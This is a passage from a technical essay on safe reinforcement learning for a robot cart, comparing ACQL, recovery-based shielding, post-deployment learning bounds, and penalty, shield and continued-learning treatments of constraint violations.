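Training episodes always last 1,000 steps, even after a violation. But the cart does not learn to leave red from the safety value, because that value is the lowest margin reached. If the margin is −1 where the cart stands, the lowest margin is −1 whether it leaves at once or stays. Only driving deeper into red scores worse. Continuing after a violation still helps the cart learn how to get from one place to another, because the program relabels each episode as if the place the cart finally reached had been its goal.

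The limit applies to an expectation, so it does not bound the probability of a violation. Suppose the lowest margin is +1 if the cart gets through a slippery entrance, which happens with probability 0.9, and −1 otherwise. The expected minimum is 0.8, so the action passes despite a 0.1 probability of a violation. Manganaris and colleagues state that the converged policy never incurs a violation if violations can be avoided. This holds when outcomes are certain, but not when the agent can choose between a safe corridor and a faster, slippery one.

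Their convergence proof assumes a finite environment and a safety discount factor that tends to 1, but in the experiments they capped the factor at 0.98. If the safety margin is 1 now and will unavoidably be −1 after k steps, the learned safety value is 1 − 2 · 0.98ᵏ, which is positive for k ≥ 35. A state can therefore count as safe even though the cart can no longer avoid a crash 35 or more steps away.

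They tested ACQL on three simulated robots, with five training runs per task. The Logical Options Framework, one of two rival methods, trains a separate policy for each subgoal and charges 1,000 for every unsafe step. The other, CRM-RS, rewards progress through an automaton and ends the episode in a sink. The table gives the percentage of successful test episodes:

| Task | Robot | ACQL | Options, with penalty | CRM-RS, with termination |
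|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal, avoid a region | Point mass | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| | Quadcopter | 95.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| | Four-legged | 85.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Loop between two goals, avoid a region | Point mass | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Quadcopter | 82.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Four-legged | 77.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The loop task is similar to the cart's. An episode counted as a success if the robot completed one loop within 1,000 steps and was never unsafe, so these success rates provide little evidence about whether the robot could patrol forever.

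Manganaris and colleagues conclude that termination and penalties do not reliably keep robots out of forbidden regions, but the comparison cannot establish this. CRM-RS succeeded in at most 1.2 per cent of episodes on a task with two goals in sequence and no danger, so its difficulty was in reaching goals. When they removed goal relabelling from ACQL, its success rate fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent. They report no run of ACQL with termination.

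A different test supports the minimum itself. They replaced it with a discounted sum of violation costs, using the best of four limits and leaving everything else unchanged. Success on the tasks with danger fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent.

None of this protects the robot while it learns. One training action in ten was random, or about 100 in a 1,000-step episode, and the safety value did not filter them.

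### Recovering before the violation

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) also point out that ACQL gives no explicit guarantee during learning. Their method trains two policies, one for the task and a backup that minimizes the probability of a violation. Before each step, the program estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and following the backup from then on. If the risk is too high, the backup acts instead.

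The risks permitted at each step must add up to no more than the total limit. With a limit of 5 per cent and episodes of 1,000 steps, each step may carry a risk of 0.005 per cent. This keeps small risks from adding up past the limit, as they can with simpler shields, but the backup has to take over very often if the task policy cannot avoid risk.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove a guarantee that holds from the start of training if the transition probabilities are known. If the program estimates the probabilities from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the risk directly, without a model, they prove only that learning converges.

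"Recovery" here means turning back before the rule is broken. The backup learns from a cost of 1 on a violation, discounted only when the violation occurs, so its value is a probability. It needs no data from after the violation, so ending the episode there does not harm its learning.

Getting off red matters more in reset-free training, where nobody returns the cart to the start. A program can reset the automaton to its initial state but cannot move the cart, so each new attempt begins where the last one failed, and a cart that cannot leave red has no further attempts. Wachi and colleagues describe an algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) that requires the agent always to be able to return to its safe initial state, which would also keep the cart out of the ditch.

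### Learning after deployment

A cart can also keep learning after someone has tested it and put it to work. Whether to allow this is a separate decision from what to do when a training episode ends, because any later update can undo a property the test established.

Suppose the value in the table is 0.95 for the safe corridor and 0.90 for the slippery one. A test confirms that the cart takes the safe corridor. Then the camera falsely detects red there, and the episode ends with a target of 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the safe corridor's value falls to 0.855, so the cart takes the slippery corridor next time and the test result no longer holds.

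Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound how far the policy can exceed its safety limit over K updates. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − Kδ. At δ = 0.001, this minimum is 90 per cent for 100 updates and zero for 1,000. A smaller δ needs only slightly more data, but if a cart never stops learning, the minimum eventually reaches zero for any fixed δ.

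The larger obstacle is the amount of data needed per update, which grows with the number of parameters in the policy. For a network with 10,000 parameters, gradient samples between −1 and 1, an error tolerance of 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the bound requires about 140 million episodes per update. Mestres and colleagues used far more practical settings to train a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that some assumptions of the theory did not hold in those experiments. Both robots learned in simulation and ran on hardware without further training.

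A fixed shield is easier to rely on after deployment. It checks each action regardless of what the table contains, so its guarantee holds after every update as long as its model remains accurate. Without a shield, the designer can turn off learning at deployment, or collect new data on the working cart, train a copy of the policy elsewhere and test it before replacing the old one.

### Choosing a treatment

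| | Penalty with termination | Shielding | Continued learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations during training | The cart learns by crashing, at most once per episode | None if the model covers everything that can happen; some if the shield permits or estimates risks | Possibly many in one episode |
| Model needed | None | What can happen after each action, and for probabilistic shields how likely it is | None, but the designer must define a cost or a safety margin |
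| Effect on goal visits | A large penalty can make standing still the best policy | Can block the only route to a goal | The cart can resume its visits after red, and may cross red to reach goals if the cost is too low |
| Behaviour after a violation | Untrained | Outside the guarantee; needs a fallback | Trained, if the cost makes leaving better than staying |
| What is guaranteed | With a small enough penalty and discounting only at rewarded steps, the best policy has the highest satisfaction probability | Safety or a bounded risk while the model is right, but no progress towards the goals | At best, an expected cost within the limit once learning has converged |

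Penalizing a violation and ending the episode works well in a simulator, where a crash only means a restart, and for violations that cannot be repaired. A shield is the better choice for a physical machine if even the first crash is unacceptable and an engineer can describe what would cause it. Continuing to learn after a violation is worth the extra violations it brings when the machine can recover, when time spent in danger adds to the damage, or when returning the machine to the start takes a lot of time or money.

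The same machine may need different treatments for different violations. When a warehouse cart rolls over a painted line, it could receive a penalty for each step on the line and keep learning. Because the cart must never hit a person, a shield could block every move that might lead to a collision.
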